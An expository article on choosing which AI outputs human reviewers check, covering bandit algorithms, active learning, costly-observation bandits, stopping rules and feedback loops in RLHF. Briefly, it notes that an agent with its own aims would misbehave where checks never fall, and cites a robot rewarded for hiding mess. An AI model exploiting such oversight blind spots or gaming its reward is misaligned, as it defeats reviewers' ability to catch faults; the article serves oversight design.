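# Allocating Scarce Human Oversight with Bandit and Active Learning Methods

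## The problem of choosing what people check

Human oversight of an AI system requires people to review its outputs. Large systems produce far more than people can read, so they need a rule for choosing which outputs to check. Most proposals for such a rule come from two areas of statistics and machine learning. Bandit methods balance trying out options against returning to the option that has worked best so far. Active learning picks the items whose labels will improve a model most.

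Suppose a company runs an assistant that produces a million outputs a month, including code, answers to medical questions and summaries of documents. Its reviewers have time to read 4,000 of them carefully. Each reading is a *check*, which here means any costly human judgement of an output, such as a review, audit, grade or label. The 4,000 checks are the *oversight budget*, and the rule for choosing which outputs to check is the *allocation policy*. The simplest policy chooses at random, giving every output the same *selection probability* of 0.4 percent.

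Developers need people to check models at several stages. During training, models learn from labels that people provide. In evaluations, specialists grade long pieces of work, and a single grade can take hours. After release, reviewers read samples of live traffic to look for errors and misuse. The time and expertise needed for a judgement vary enormously between tasks. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), marking every phoneme in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording, and marking gene and disease names in biomedical text usually requires a biologist with a doctorate.

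### Four goals for one budget

How useful 4,000 random checks are depends on whether the company wants to estimate how often the system fails or to catch the failures. Suppose 2,000 of the million outputs (0.2 percent) are seriously bad. A random sample of 4,000 will contain about eight of these. That is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate (somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 percent), but reviewers who find eight bad outputs will miss the other 1,992.

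If the company wants to catch bad outputs, it can catch far more than a random draw would by checking the riskiest ones. Suppose it has an automatic risk score, and the 20,000 highest-scoring outputs include half of the bad ones. Reviewers who use the whole budget on those 20,000 will catch about 200 bad outputs, 25 times as many as with a random draw. But the failure rate they see will be 5 percent, 25 times the rate for the whole system, and they will learn nothing about the thousand bad outputs with lower scores. Statisticians can correct for uneven sampling by weighting each checked output by one over its selection probability, but this can't account for outputs that had no chance of being selected.

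Training a better model calls for a different sample again. A person's label adds little when an automatic classifier is already nearly certain that an output is bad. Labels help more on borderline cases, but many of these turn out to be harmless, so a budget spent on them catches fewer bad outputs.

The fourth goal is deterrence, which matters when someone who influences the outputs can react to the checking. This could be a contractor who writes some of them, a user trying to misuse the system, or perhaps an AI agent with its own aims. They respond to how likely they think a check is, so a category that reviewers never check is the safest place to misbehave, even if its record is clean. Whether targeted checking is better than random checking depends on which of these goals it is meant to serve.

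### Bandit problems

A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among options of unknown value, where each choice normally reveals only the value of the option chosen. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, so the options are called *arms*. In the running case, the arms can be the three categories of output. Each round is one check, and the reward is 1 if the reviewer finds a fault and 0 otherwise. This reward fits the goal of catching bad outputs but not the other three goals.

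The usual yardstick is *regret*, the total value lost compared with always making the best choice. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it over T rounds as

R(T) = T · μₘₐₓ − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

where μₘₐₓ is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) the average reward of the arm chosen in round t. If 30 percent of code outputs are faulty and 10 percent of medical answers, every check of a medical answer adds 0.2 to the regret, because it finds a fifth of a fault fewer on average.

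The obvious policy of always checking the category with the highest fault rate so far can fail badly. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show why this greedy rule fails with an example of two options. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 3/4. The learner tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, option 2 gives 0 on its only trial and the learner never returns to it, losing an average of 1/4 per round. More rounds do not help, because the learner gets no further evidence about option 2. A reviewing team has the same problem if it samples a category once, finds no fault and never checks it again.

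The tension is between *exploration*, choosing in order to learn, and *exploitation*, choosing what already looks best. Three standard rules handle it differently.

*Epsilon-greedy* takes the option that looks best, except that in a fraction ε of rounds it picks an option uniformly at random.

*Upper confidence bound*, or UCB, adds to each option's average a margin for uncertainty and takes the option with the highest total. In the version that Slivkins gives, an option with average reward m after n trials scores

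m + √(2 ln T / n)

An option can score highly because it has produced good results or because hardly anyone has tried it, and either is a reason to choose it.

*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each option's true value, draws one value from each distribution, and chooses the option with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, represent each option's success rate with a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Both start at 1, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β.

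In this worked example of one round, reviewers have used 210 of the month's 4,000 checks and must choose what to check next. Small errors count as faults so that the rates are high enough for easy arithmetic.

| Category | Checks so far | Faults found | Fault rate | Chance under epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | UCB score | Chance under Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
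| Medical answers | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.51 | under 0.01 |
| Summaries | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.49 | 0.31 |

The greedy rule checks more code. Epsilon-greedy almost always does the same, and when it explores it is as likely to pick medical answers, which 100 checks have all but ruled out, as summaries, about which the reviewers know very little. For UCB, 2 ln 4,000 is about 16.6. The margin is therefore √(16.6/100) = 0.41 for the two well-tested categories and √(16.6/10) = 1.29 for summaries, and summaries win easily. (A score above 1 is impossible as a fault rate. It means only that ten checks rule nothing out.)

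Thompson sampling draws from beta distributions with parameters (31, 71) for code, (11, 91) for medical answers and (3, 9) for summaries. One set of draws might be 0.28, 0.12 and 0.35. The draw for summaries is the highest, so the next check goes to a summary. Over many sets of draws, summaries would have the highest draw 31 times in 100, which is also the probability, given the record so far, that they are the worst category.

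Suppose the reviewer reads a summary and finds nothing wrong. The summaries' distribution becomes (3, 10) and their UCB score falls from 1.49 to 1.41, which is still the highest. If a fifth of the further summaries checked are faulty, UCB will choose about 55 more summaries before it returns to code.

Foster and Rakhlin prove that, with K options and ignoring logarithmic factors, epsilon-greedy keeps regret to the order of K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) if ε is well chosen. UCB keeps it to the order of √(KT), which no algorithm can beat in the worst case. For three categories and 4,000 checks, these expressions equal about 363 and 110. The figures show only relative growth, not expected regret, because the constants are missing. Epsilon-greedy does worse because it keeps exploring options that the evidence has already ruled out.

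The guarantees are less useful when bad outputs are rare. Even with T held at 4,000, shrinking the UCB margin to one percentage point takes about 166,000 checks of a single category, more than three years of the company's budget. If the true fault rates are 0.1 and 0.5 percent, the margins are far larger than the rates, and this form of UCB will spread its checks almost evenly, much like a policy that does not learn. Slivkins lists refinements with better bounds for some reward distributions, but eight bad outputs are too few for any refinement to help much. The basic model also assumes that each category's fault rate stays fixed whatever the reviewers do, which is false when deterrence is a goal. A separate "adversarial" version of the problem allows rewards to change arbitrarily.

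### Active learning

*Active learning* means choosing which items to label so that a model learns more from each label. In the common pool-based form, as Settles describes it, a learner starts with a few labelled items and a large unlabelled pool. It fits a model, uses the model to pick the next items from the pool, gets their labels from a person, and fits the model again. In the stream-based form, items arrive one at a time and the learner must decide immediately whether to request a label, which is closer to what a team reviewing live traffic does.

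Settles illustrates the possible gain from choosing what to label with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points got 70 percent of the rest right, compared with 90 percent when the 30 points were chosen near its own dividing line. The gap was smaller on real text. After 30 labels, a classifier separating baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81 percent accuracy when it chose the posts to label and 73 percent when they were chosen at random.

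Ideally, the learner would choose the set of items whose labels produce the most accurate model. Tron, Celisse and colleagues (2026) point out in *k-Volume* that this is impossible in practice, because comparing candidate sets would require labeling all of them. Learners therefore rank candidates by a substitute score, the *acquisition rule*.

The oldest family of rules selects the items the classifier is least certain about. One version scores an item by 1 minus the probability of its most likely label. An output rated 55 percent likely to be bad scores 0.45 and one rated 98 percent likely to be bad scores 0.02, so a person checks the first. These rules keep selecting items near the current boundary between good and bad, and Tron and colleagues note that they miss regions the learner has never explored. If no one has labelled a type of failure, the classifier can be confident and wrong about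 it, and in that case an uncertainty rule will not send it to a reviewer.

Another family trains several models and looks for items on which they disagree. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) measures the disagreement by vote entropy,

−Σ v(y) ln v(y)

where v(y) is the share of the models that vote for label y. Five models that split three to two on an output give 0.67, and a unanimous five give 0. Near-copies among the models can inflate the measure.

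Expected information is a stricter test that measures how much a label would change the learner's beliefs about which model is right. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) describes the best-known rule of this type, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which scores an item by the mutual information between its predicted label and the model's parameters. The score equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose two outputs both have an average predicted probability of 50 percent. On the first, every plausible model predicts 50 percent, so a label would give no information about which model is right, and the score is 0. On the second, half the models predict 99 percent and half predict 1 percent, so a label would be strong evidence against one half, and the score is 0.92 bits out of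 1. A plain uncertainty rule ranks the two outputs equally. The difference matters for human judgement because people still disagree on some questions however many of them answer.

Diversity rules select items far from everything already labelled, without using the model's predictions. They sample the pool broadly, but can use up labels where the classifier already performs well. Sampling uniformly from the pool reproduces its mix of outputs, and Tron and colleagues warn that it tends to miss underrepresented labels. In oversight, "bad" is nearly always such a label. Tron and colleagues also report that no family of rules beats the others in all cases, and that the best recent methods combine several. One combination they cite switches at random between an acquisition rule and a uniform draw, which amounts to epsilon-greedy applied to labelling.

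Active learning and bandit methods optimise different things, although they are similar enough that people use the names loosely. Bandit methods minimise regret, which depends on the value collected in every round. In active learning, as Foster and Rakhlin describe it, the learner chooses its data but "earns no reward along the way"; only the quality of the knowledge at the end counts. Suppose reviewers have established beyond doubt that 30 percent of code outputs are faulty and that no other category comes close. A bandit rule will check code for the rest of the month because code has the highest fault rate, while a method for estimating each category's fault rate will stop checking code because that rate is already known. What Slivkins calls pure exploration falls between the two. Its aim is to identify the best arm at the end, and the rewards along the way do not matter. Good regret-minimising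 algorithms also do reasonably well at this, though specialised ones can do better.

### Comparing two responses

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one, and much of the labelling for language models consists of *preference comparisons*, in which a person judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response.

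To turn such judgements into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 95 percent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level.

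A *reward model* is trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an output. Developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model can then score millions of outputs that no person will see, and those scores guide further training. Any gap in the few thousand comparisons carries over to both the scores and the training.

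Liu and colleagues derive how much information one comparison adds to a simple reward model. It is the product of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of preferring one response, and a term that grows with the difference between the two responses' features. The first factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, about a fifth as much. Two nearly identical responses also have a p near 0.5, but comparing them adds little information because their features barely differ. The most informative pairs therefore combine a p near 0.5 with a large difference in features. Liu and colleagues list the acquisition rules used to select pairs, including the variance of the estimated difference in reward, the entropy of the predicted preference and expected information gain. Annotators also differ in reliability, and some methods choose the annotator along with the pair.

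In the bandit version, called a *duelling bandit*, the algorithm chooses two options and learns only which one won. Slivkins traces the motive to web search, where comparing two results pages measures satisfaction much more reliably than giving one page a numerical rating. With language models, the options can be candidate responses to a prompt. A duelling bandit is designed to show people good responses while it learns, whereas active learning will show them two poor ones if the comparison improves the reward model.

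### Origins in AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) named the shortage of human judgement as a research problem in AI safety, calling it scalable oversight. Its example is an office-cleaning robot, ideally judged by how happy the user would be after examining the result closely for a few hours. No one can do that for every training run, but signals that are easier to collect, such as visible dirt on the floor, can reward a robot for hiding the mess. The paper proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of episodes but are evaluated on all of them. Those episodes could be chosen at random or, in the active setting that the paper described as more interesting, the agent could request feedback where it would help most.

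Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, explained why the feedback takes so much human time in an essay, *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital. A set of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers, but a question-answering system needs people to judge its own answers. Those answers change as it learns, so people have to keep supplying new judgements. Christiano suggested training an evaluator alongside the system to predict human ratings, and directing people to the most informative cases. He also saw an advantage in asking people to compare answers rather than score them, because the standard for a high score has to move as a system improves, while "this answer is better than that one" means the same thing throughout. The following year he and several colleagues tried much of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents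 on Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions, and taught some new behaviours with about an hour of a person's time.

A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), splits scalable oversight into two difficulties: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate at all. Allocation policies address only the first. If reviewers cannot tell whether a summary of a long book is accurate, choosing more carefully which summaries they check will not help.

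### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about allocation policies comes from theorems, simulated experiments and the records of working inspection systems. A theorem holds for every case that meets its assumptions, and it can establish a limit that no policy will exceed. But a real review queue may not meet those assumptions, because fault rates drift, reviewers make mistakes, and outputs do not arrive independently of one another.

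In a typical simulation, researchers take a fully labeled dataset, hide the labels, and compare policies that reveal a few at a time. Because the researchers have the labels for the items a policy skipped, they can measure what it missed. They can also repeat the simulation from different starting points, and Tron and colleagues ran each of their simulations ten times. But the labels are fixed in advance, revealing them takes no effort, and nobody in the dataset is trying to avoid a check.

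Tax authorities, border inspectors and content moderators face people who try to avoid checks, and their records reflect real costs and reviewer fatigue. But those records usually don't show what inspectors would have found in the cases they didn't check. An agency that finds fault in half of the cases it opens may have an excellent targeting rule, or it may be looking in one familiar place and missing worse cases elsewhere. The hit rate is the same either way. The agency can distinguish the two only if it selects some checks at random, or by another rule with known probabilities.

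## When a check is worth its cost, and how checking stops too early

In the running example, someone had to decide that the company would have 4,000 checks a month. Standard bandit theory doesn't help with that decision, because it assumes the learner sees the result of every choice at no cost. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, study what changes when seeing the result has a cost. One of their motivating cases is the moderation of messages that soon disappear, where software has to decide about each message at once and a person has to spend time finding out whether it decided correctly.

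### Paying to see the result

In this version of the problem the options are things the company can do with a request, such as sending it to model 1 or model 2, and checking is a separate decision. In each round the learner chooses an option, which earns a reward between 0 and 1 that the learner does not see. It can pay a known cost c to see it. The reward counts whether or not anyone looks, so with n checks

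total regret = regret from poor choices + c · n

If a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0, then c = 5 means that making one check is as bad as losing five good answers.

Tucker and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can keep total regret below the order of c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Suppose the success rates of the two models differ by Δ. Finding out which is better takes about 1/Δ² checks, which adds c/Δ² to the regret. Using the worse model for all T requests without finding out adds ΔT. As Δ grows, the first amount falls and the second rises, so the hardest case is the gap at which they are equal, Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), where each is c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With a million requests and c = 5, that gap is 1.7 percentage points and the regret is on the order of 17,000.

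If results are free, the same 1/Δ² trials lose at most Δ each, or 1/Δ in total. This equals ΔT when Δ = 1/√T, which gives the usual total loss of √T, or 1,000 for a million requests. The explanation comes from *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016. They had in mind agents that learn from human ratings and must ask for each one. They also considered agents that make a sequence of decisions, where some situations come up whatever the agent does. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a rating of that position cannot change how the agent plays, and the agent should not ask for one. Schulze and Evans (2018) followed up on the same problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, but according to Tucker and colleagues, the heavy computation limited their bandit tests to 40 rounds.

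### When the check is also the decision

In an older problem, called apple tasting, the check is part of the decision itself. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, describe a packing plant where a worker judges each apple by its appearance and either sends it to market or bites it. Only a bite reveals whether the apple is rotten, but the plant cannot sell a bitten apple, and a rotten one does harm if it reaches the market. Fraud investigation has the same form, since a card company gets immediate information about a transaction only by investigating it.

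Set the cost of investigating an honest transaction at 1, the cost of investigating a fraudulent one at a, and the cost of letting a fraud through at b. Comparing the expected costs under Grant and Leslie's model shows that it pays to investigate when the probability of fraud is above

1 / (1 + b − a)

With a = 1 and b = 50, the threshold is 2 percent. Anything above it is worth checking even if nobody learns from the result.

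This is why apple tasting is easier than paying a separate fee to look. Biting a rotten apple is the right decision and also provides information, whereas the fee buys only information. Theorists classify apple tasting as "easy", with worst-case regret of order √T. Krueger and colleagues note that bandits with a fee are in the "hard" class, where worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3). Grant and Leslie prove that Thompson sampling comes close to the √T rate when an item's chance of a fault is a logistic function of its features.

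A learner that seldom sees true labels can make many mistakes even on an easy problem. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which exactly one kind of item is bad and the learner does not know which. If it saw every true label, it would need to make only one mistake. If it sees the label only after calling an item bad, its mistakes grow with √T, because it learns nothing when it calls an item good. The problem is easier when exactly one kind of item is good, because the learner can call every item bad until it finds the good kind, making at most one mistake. Rare serious failures of an AI system resemble the harder version, because the natural guess is "good" and that guess brings no feedback.

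A review team can at least choose the order in which it reviews items. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, show that for some problems this freedom keeps the number of mistakes constant, or growing no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. By their criteria, though, it gains almost nothing in the example with one bad kind, where mistakes still grow roughly as the square root of the number of items.

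### How many checks to buy

The simplest way to set a budget is to buy a fixed number of checks at the start and then stop. Tucker and colleagues build this rule on top of an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB or Thompson sampling, whose regret over n observed rounds is at most K√n for some constant K. (K here measures how hard the problem is; it is not the number of options.) Average regret is then K/√n per round. They assume that the average gets no worse after the checks stop, so over all T rounds the regret from poor choices is at most TK/√n. Adding the cost of the checks gives

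cn + TK/√n

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = TK / (2n^(3/2)), and therefore

n = (TK / 2c)^(2/3)

For T = 1,000,000, K = 1 and c = 5, the quantity in brackets is 100,000 and n is about 2,154. The table shows how n changes with the number of outputs and the cost of a check.

| Outputs | Cost per check | Checks | Share checked | Spent on checks | Bound on loss from poor choices |
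| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 2,154 | 0.22% | 10,772 | 21,544 |
| 8,000,000 | 5 | 8,618 | 0.11% | 43,089 | 86,177 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 539 | 0.05% | 21,544 | 43,089 |

When a system produces eight times as many outputs, people should check four times as many of them, which halves the share they check. On this model, a company that always reviews the same percentage will check too little when it has few outputs or too much when it has many. If each check becomes eight times as expensive, the company should do a quarter as many, which doubles its total spending on checks.

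The total is not very sensitive to n. Making half as many checks as the formula recommends raises the total by 11 percent, and making twice as many raises it by 14 percent. The budget of 4,000 in the running example would be optimal if a check cost about as much as two good answers.

The constant K matters much more. In their experiments, Tucker and colleagues used a formula for K that gives about 47 for two options, a million rounds and a 5 percent chance of error. That raises the recommended number of checks from 2,154 to about 28,000. The theory is therefore a better guide to how a budget should grow than to how large it should be. It also assumes that the company can buy as many checks as it likes at cost c. If a failure is so serious that a check costs only a thousandth as much, the recommended number is 630,000 even with K = 1, which a team that can read 4,000 outputs a month cannot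 supply.

### Stopping rules that use the results

A fixed number wastes checks when one option is obviously better. Tucker and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive rule that they call Worth-it-Width. It keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each option's average reward, and provisionally picks the option with the highest lower bound. The upper bound of any rival minus this lower bound is the most that the company could be losing per round by not choosing the rival. Checking continues, on whichever of the two leading candidates has had fewer checks, until the largest such loss is below

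w = (8c · ln(2kT/δ) / T)^(1/3)

where k is the number of options and δ the accepted chance of error. For two options, a million requests, c = 5 and δ = 0.05, w is about 0.09. The rule stops once it is confident that its choice is within nine percentage points of the best. Resolving a smaller difference could cost more than choosing the wrong option.

Neither method considers which particular output would be most useful to check. For that, Tucker and colleagues use a more general test. Let Φ be an upper bound on the regret per round, given what the learner has seen so far. The learner buys a check if

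(T − t) · (Φ now − Φ after the check) ≥ c

that is, if the reduction in possible loss over all remaining rounds is worth at least the price. In their contextual version each choice has a list of features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Φ then depends on how uncertain the weights are in the least-explored direction. The learner can work out how much a check would reduce this uncertainty before seeing the result, because the reduction depends on the features alone. A request similar to hundreds that people have already checked won't reduce it by much, but an unusual one may.

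Tucker and colleagues tested the rules on simulated pairs of options whose success rates differed by a gap Δ, over 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. The fixed-number rule did about equally well whatever the gap, since it doesn't adapt. The general test did at least as well as Worth-it-Width for every gap and run length, and much better for small gaps. An earlier stopping rule by Krueger and colleagues often committed sooner. This helped when the gap was small and the run short, but the rule was much more likely to commit to the wrong option, which did more harm in longer runs. A version of UCB that kept checking until one option was clearly ahead did no better than checking every round, because it never checked the weaker option often enough to rule it out.

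They also used a dataset from Yahoo's front page, where the site had placed articles at random. This makes it possible to replay the data and estimate fairly how another policy would have done. The contextual rule matched a regression model that had trained on all the available data with no penalty for using labels, while the fixed-number rule requested more labels than it needed. As with any simulation on existing labels, the result doesn't show how the rules would perform with reviewers who tire or disagree. The contextual rule is also a heuristic, without the regret guarantee that the other two have.

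### How a rule stops for good

Suppose the items arrive with no distinguishing features, and a deterministic rule decides from past results whether to request another check. Tucker and colleagues point out that the first time the rule declines, it produces no new evidence, so it declines in every later round too.

This is the correct behaviour if nothing ever changes. Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to check for a while and then stop altogether, because the information would be worth even less later, when fewer rounds remain to use it. But if the company replaces the model a week after the last check, the rule provides no way to detect the change.

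A rule can also stop too early because it evaluates checks one at a time. In the running example, reviewers had found faults in 30 of 100 code outputs and 2 of 10 summaries. One more faulty summary would raise the rate for summaries to 3 in 11, or 27 percent, still below the 30 percent for code. A single check therefore cannot change which category looks worse, and a rule that counts only the immediate effect assigns it no value. Two faulty summaries in a row would raise the rate to 33 percent, making summaries look worse than code. Krueger and colleagues' stopping rule estimates how many checks it would take to change the learner's choice, and compares their total cost with the expected loss from committing now.

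Checking can also stop too early for one category while it continues for others. Suppose outputs in category A have an error rate of 10 percent and those in category B 20 percent. Reviewers check five of each, and from then on always check the category with the higher observed rate. The probability that B shows no errors is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The probability that A shows at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Both happen about 13 percent of the time. B's observed rate is then zero, and A's stays above zero however many clean outputs follow, so the reviewers never return to B. Over the remaining 3,990 checks of a month's budget, they find about 399 errors in A, when they would have found about 798 in B.

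The true risk is higher than 13 percent, because in another 19 percent of cases neither category shows an error. If the reviewers then choose between the categories by coin toss until an error appears, the first error will be in A a third of the time, and the rule will again lock onto A. Altogether the rule locks onto the wrong category about one time in five. Starting with 20 checks of each category lowers the 13 percent to 1 percent, but only because errors are common. If the error rates were 0.1 and 0.2 percent, even 500 checks of each would leave a 14 percent chance that B shows no errors and A shows at least one.

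Even a learner that follows the best possible policy, rather than a greedy one, can settle on the wrong option, as Michael Rothschild showed in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). In his model, a shop can charge one of two prices and does not know how often customers will buy at either. It maximises its total profit, counting later profits for less than earlier ones. It eventually charges only one price, and with positive probability this is the worse of the two, an outcome economists call incomplete learning. More trials of the other price would reveal the mistake, but the shop expects to lose sales during the trials and discounts the later gains. A review team that cares mainly about this quarter's figures has a similar reason to stop exploring.

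*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) summarises later work on pricing that found a related problem. A seller who always charges the price that looks best can settle on what the literature calls an uninformative price. Sales at that price match the seller's mistaken view of demand, so the seller sees no reason to correct it.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, identify exactly when this can happen, for problems with a finite set of possible worlds. They call a possible world a decoy if its best option is not really the best, but has the same average reward in that world as in reality. In the example, a world where A's error rate is 10 percent and B's is 5 percent is a decoy. Checking A can't rule it out, because A's rate is 10 percent in reality too. If a decoy exists, the greedy rule has a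 positive probability of getting stuck forever, and if none exists, it succeeds. If the reviewers knew that the two rates add up to 30 percent, learning A's rate would also tell them B's, and the decoy would no longer be a possible world. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard problem types, though the lower bound they prove on the probability of getting stuck is sometimes very small.

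### Runaway feedback

A checking system can go wrong even if it keeps looking everywhere. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) studies software that sends police where past records show the most crime. Officers record the crime they find, and the software uses those records to decide where to send them next. As a result, it can send them to the same neighbourhoods again and again regardless of the true crime rates.

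The model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the software draws a ball, returns it and sends officers to the matching neighbourhood. If they find a crime, it adds another ball of that colour. Suppose the urn holds 60 balls for A and 40 for B, and officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to either place. Over the next 100 days, they will find about 6 crimes in 60 visits to A and 4 in 40 visits to B. The urn gains balls in the same 60 to 40 ratio, so the records appear to confirm a difference in crime that does not exist. If A's true crime rate is even slightly higher than B's, A's share of the urn keeps growing until nearly all visits go there.

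The correction leaves the prediction software alone and changes its input, giving each discovery less weight where visits are frequent. One way to do this in the urn is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add a new ball only if the second is the other colour. A's 6 discoveries then add 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 balls on average, and B's 4 add 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. With unequal crime rates, the new balls arrive in proportion to the true rates. Like any weighting by selection probability, this would not help the reviewers who have stopped checking category B.

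Ensign and colleagues also consider crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where officers go. These reports weaken the feedback but cannot remove it without the correction. User complaints might have a similar effect for an AI system, at least for faults that users can recognise.

### Preference training that gives up on responses

In online preference training, the language model being trained also produces the pairs of responses for comparison, so its own probabilities decide which responses get judged. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), this can reproduce the problem of category B. If the first few comparisons make a type of response look worse than it is, the model quickly becomes less likely to produce it, so few new comparisons include it and the mistake can persist for many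 rounds.

Their remedy, DEPO, adds a bonus for pairs unlike those already compared. The method represents each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the two responses' features, which it takes from the internal activations of a fixed language model. A matrix V adds up the vectors of past pairs, and the bonus is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

In one dimension, with a starting value of 1 in V, a direction's bonus is 1/√101, or 0.10, after 100 unit-length comparisons and 1/√5, or 0.45, after four. This bonus is the UCB margin adapted to responses that share features. Zhang and colleagues prove that regret under this bonus grows roughly as √T if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and that regret is smaller when the comparisons cover the feature space well.

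The DEPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained for three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, DEPO scored 41.6, compared with 40.1 for the best earlier exploration method and 36.1 for standard training without a bonus. On medium-difficulty programming problems, it solved 18.8 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for the next best method. On several knowledge and mathematics tests, the methods scored about the same. DEPO's comparisons were also spread more evenly across the feature space, which fits the proposed explanation, but the experiments did not track individual responses that the model had wrongly abandoned. The judge was a reward model in the main tests and a set of automatic checks in the programming test, so the results do not reflect any human disagreement. Doubling the weight on the bonus reduced the win rate on general prompts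 from 92.8 to 89.6 percent, below the 91.2 percent achieved without the bonus.

A bonus can also lead to the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse an optimistic method with three possible responses, one good and two equally bad. Suppose the good response serves as the fixed reference point and early comparisons happen to leave it out. Estimates of how the bad responses compare with the good one are then very uncertain, and optimism makes the method favour the bad ones. But the method draws both members of each pair from the same favoured set, so it keeps comparing the bad responses with each other and never learns how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16 percent, the method stays far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially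 with the range of rewards divided by a training parameter. At a ratio of 10 that is about 11,000 rounds, and at 50 it is too many to run. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified model without prompts.

### What the remedies can do

UCB and Thompson sampling, which rely on optimism and posterior sampling respectively, both keep reviewers from abandoning category B in the simple example. Suppose reviewers have found one error in five checks of A and none in five checks of B. With a horizon of 4,000, UCB returns to B after two more clean checks of A, because B's margin for uncertainty then exceeds A's observed error rate and margin combined. Thompson sampling gives B a 23 percent chance of being checked next after the first five checks of each category.

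These methods are designed for settings where every choice produces a result, so they give the learner no rule for deciding when a result is worth its cost. Krueger and colleagues note that checking always looks worse than not checking by c, the cost of the check, so a learner following either principle will never check. In *Online Decision Mediation* (2022), Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar find that optimism can make a learner check less often than it would otherwise. In their setting, software can accept a trainee doctor's diagnosis, replace it with its own or ask a senior doctor, and it learns the truth only by asking. Accepting is uncertain and might turn out well, while asking has a known cost, so optimism favours accepting.

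A *random audit share* avoids this by reserving part of the budget for outputs drawn at random, whatever the rule recommends. If 10 percent of checks are random and split evenly between A and B, one check in 20 goes to B even when the record favours A. B's first error then appears after about 100 checks on average. Once the reviewers have correctly settled on B, randomly checking A makes them miss about 20 errors over 4,000 checks, compared with 399 if they keep checking only A. But the remedy is slow when failures are rare: at an error rate of 0.2 percent, B's first error takes an average of 10,000 checks to appear, which is two and a half months of the company's budget.

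Random requests may also be less efficient than well-chosen ones. Jarrett and colleagues simulated 2,000 diagnoses from a study of Alzheimer's disease, with a trainee whose answers they had deliberately corrupted. The greedy policy wrongly accepted an average of 305 diagnoses. Adding random requests to the senior doctor in 10 percent of cases reduced this to 220. Their method, which makes requests more readily when the answer is likely to improve the model, reduced it to 90. A random schedule with the same overall rate of requests reduced it to 128, so most of the improvement came from the frequency and early timing of requests, and the rest from the choice of cases. In a synthetic test, the advantage of their method shrank as they added noise to the expert's answers. They suggest always keeping a small probability of random requests to guarantee that learning continues.

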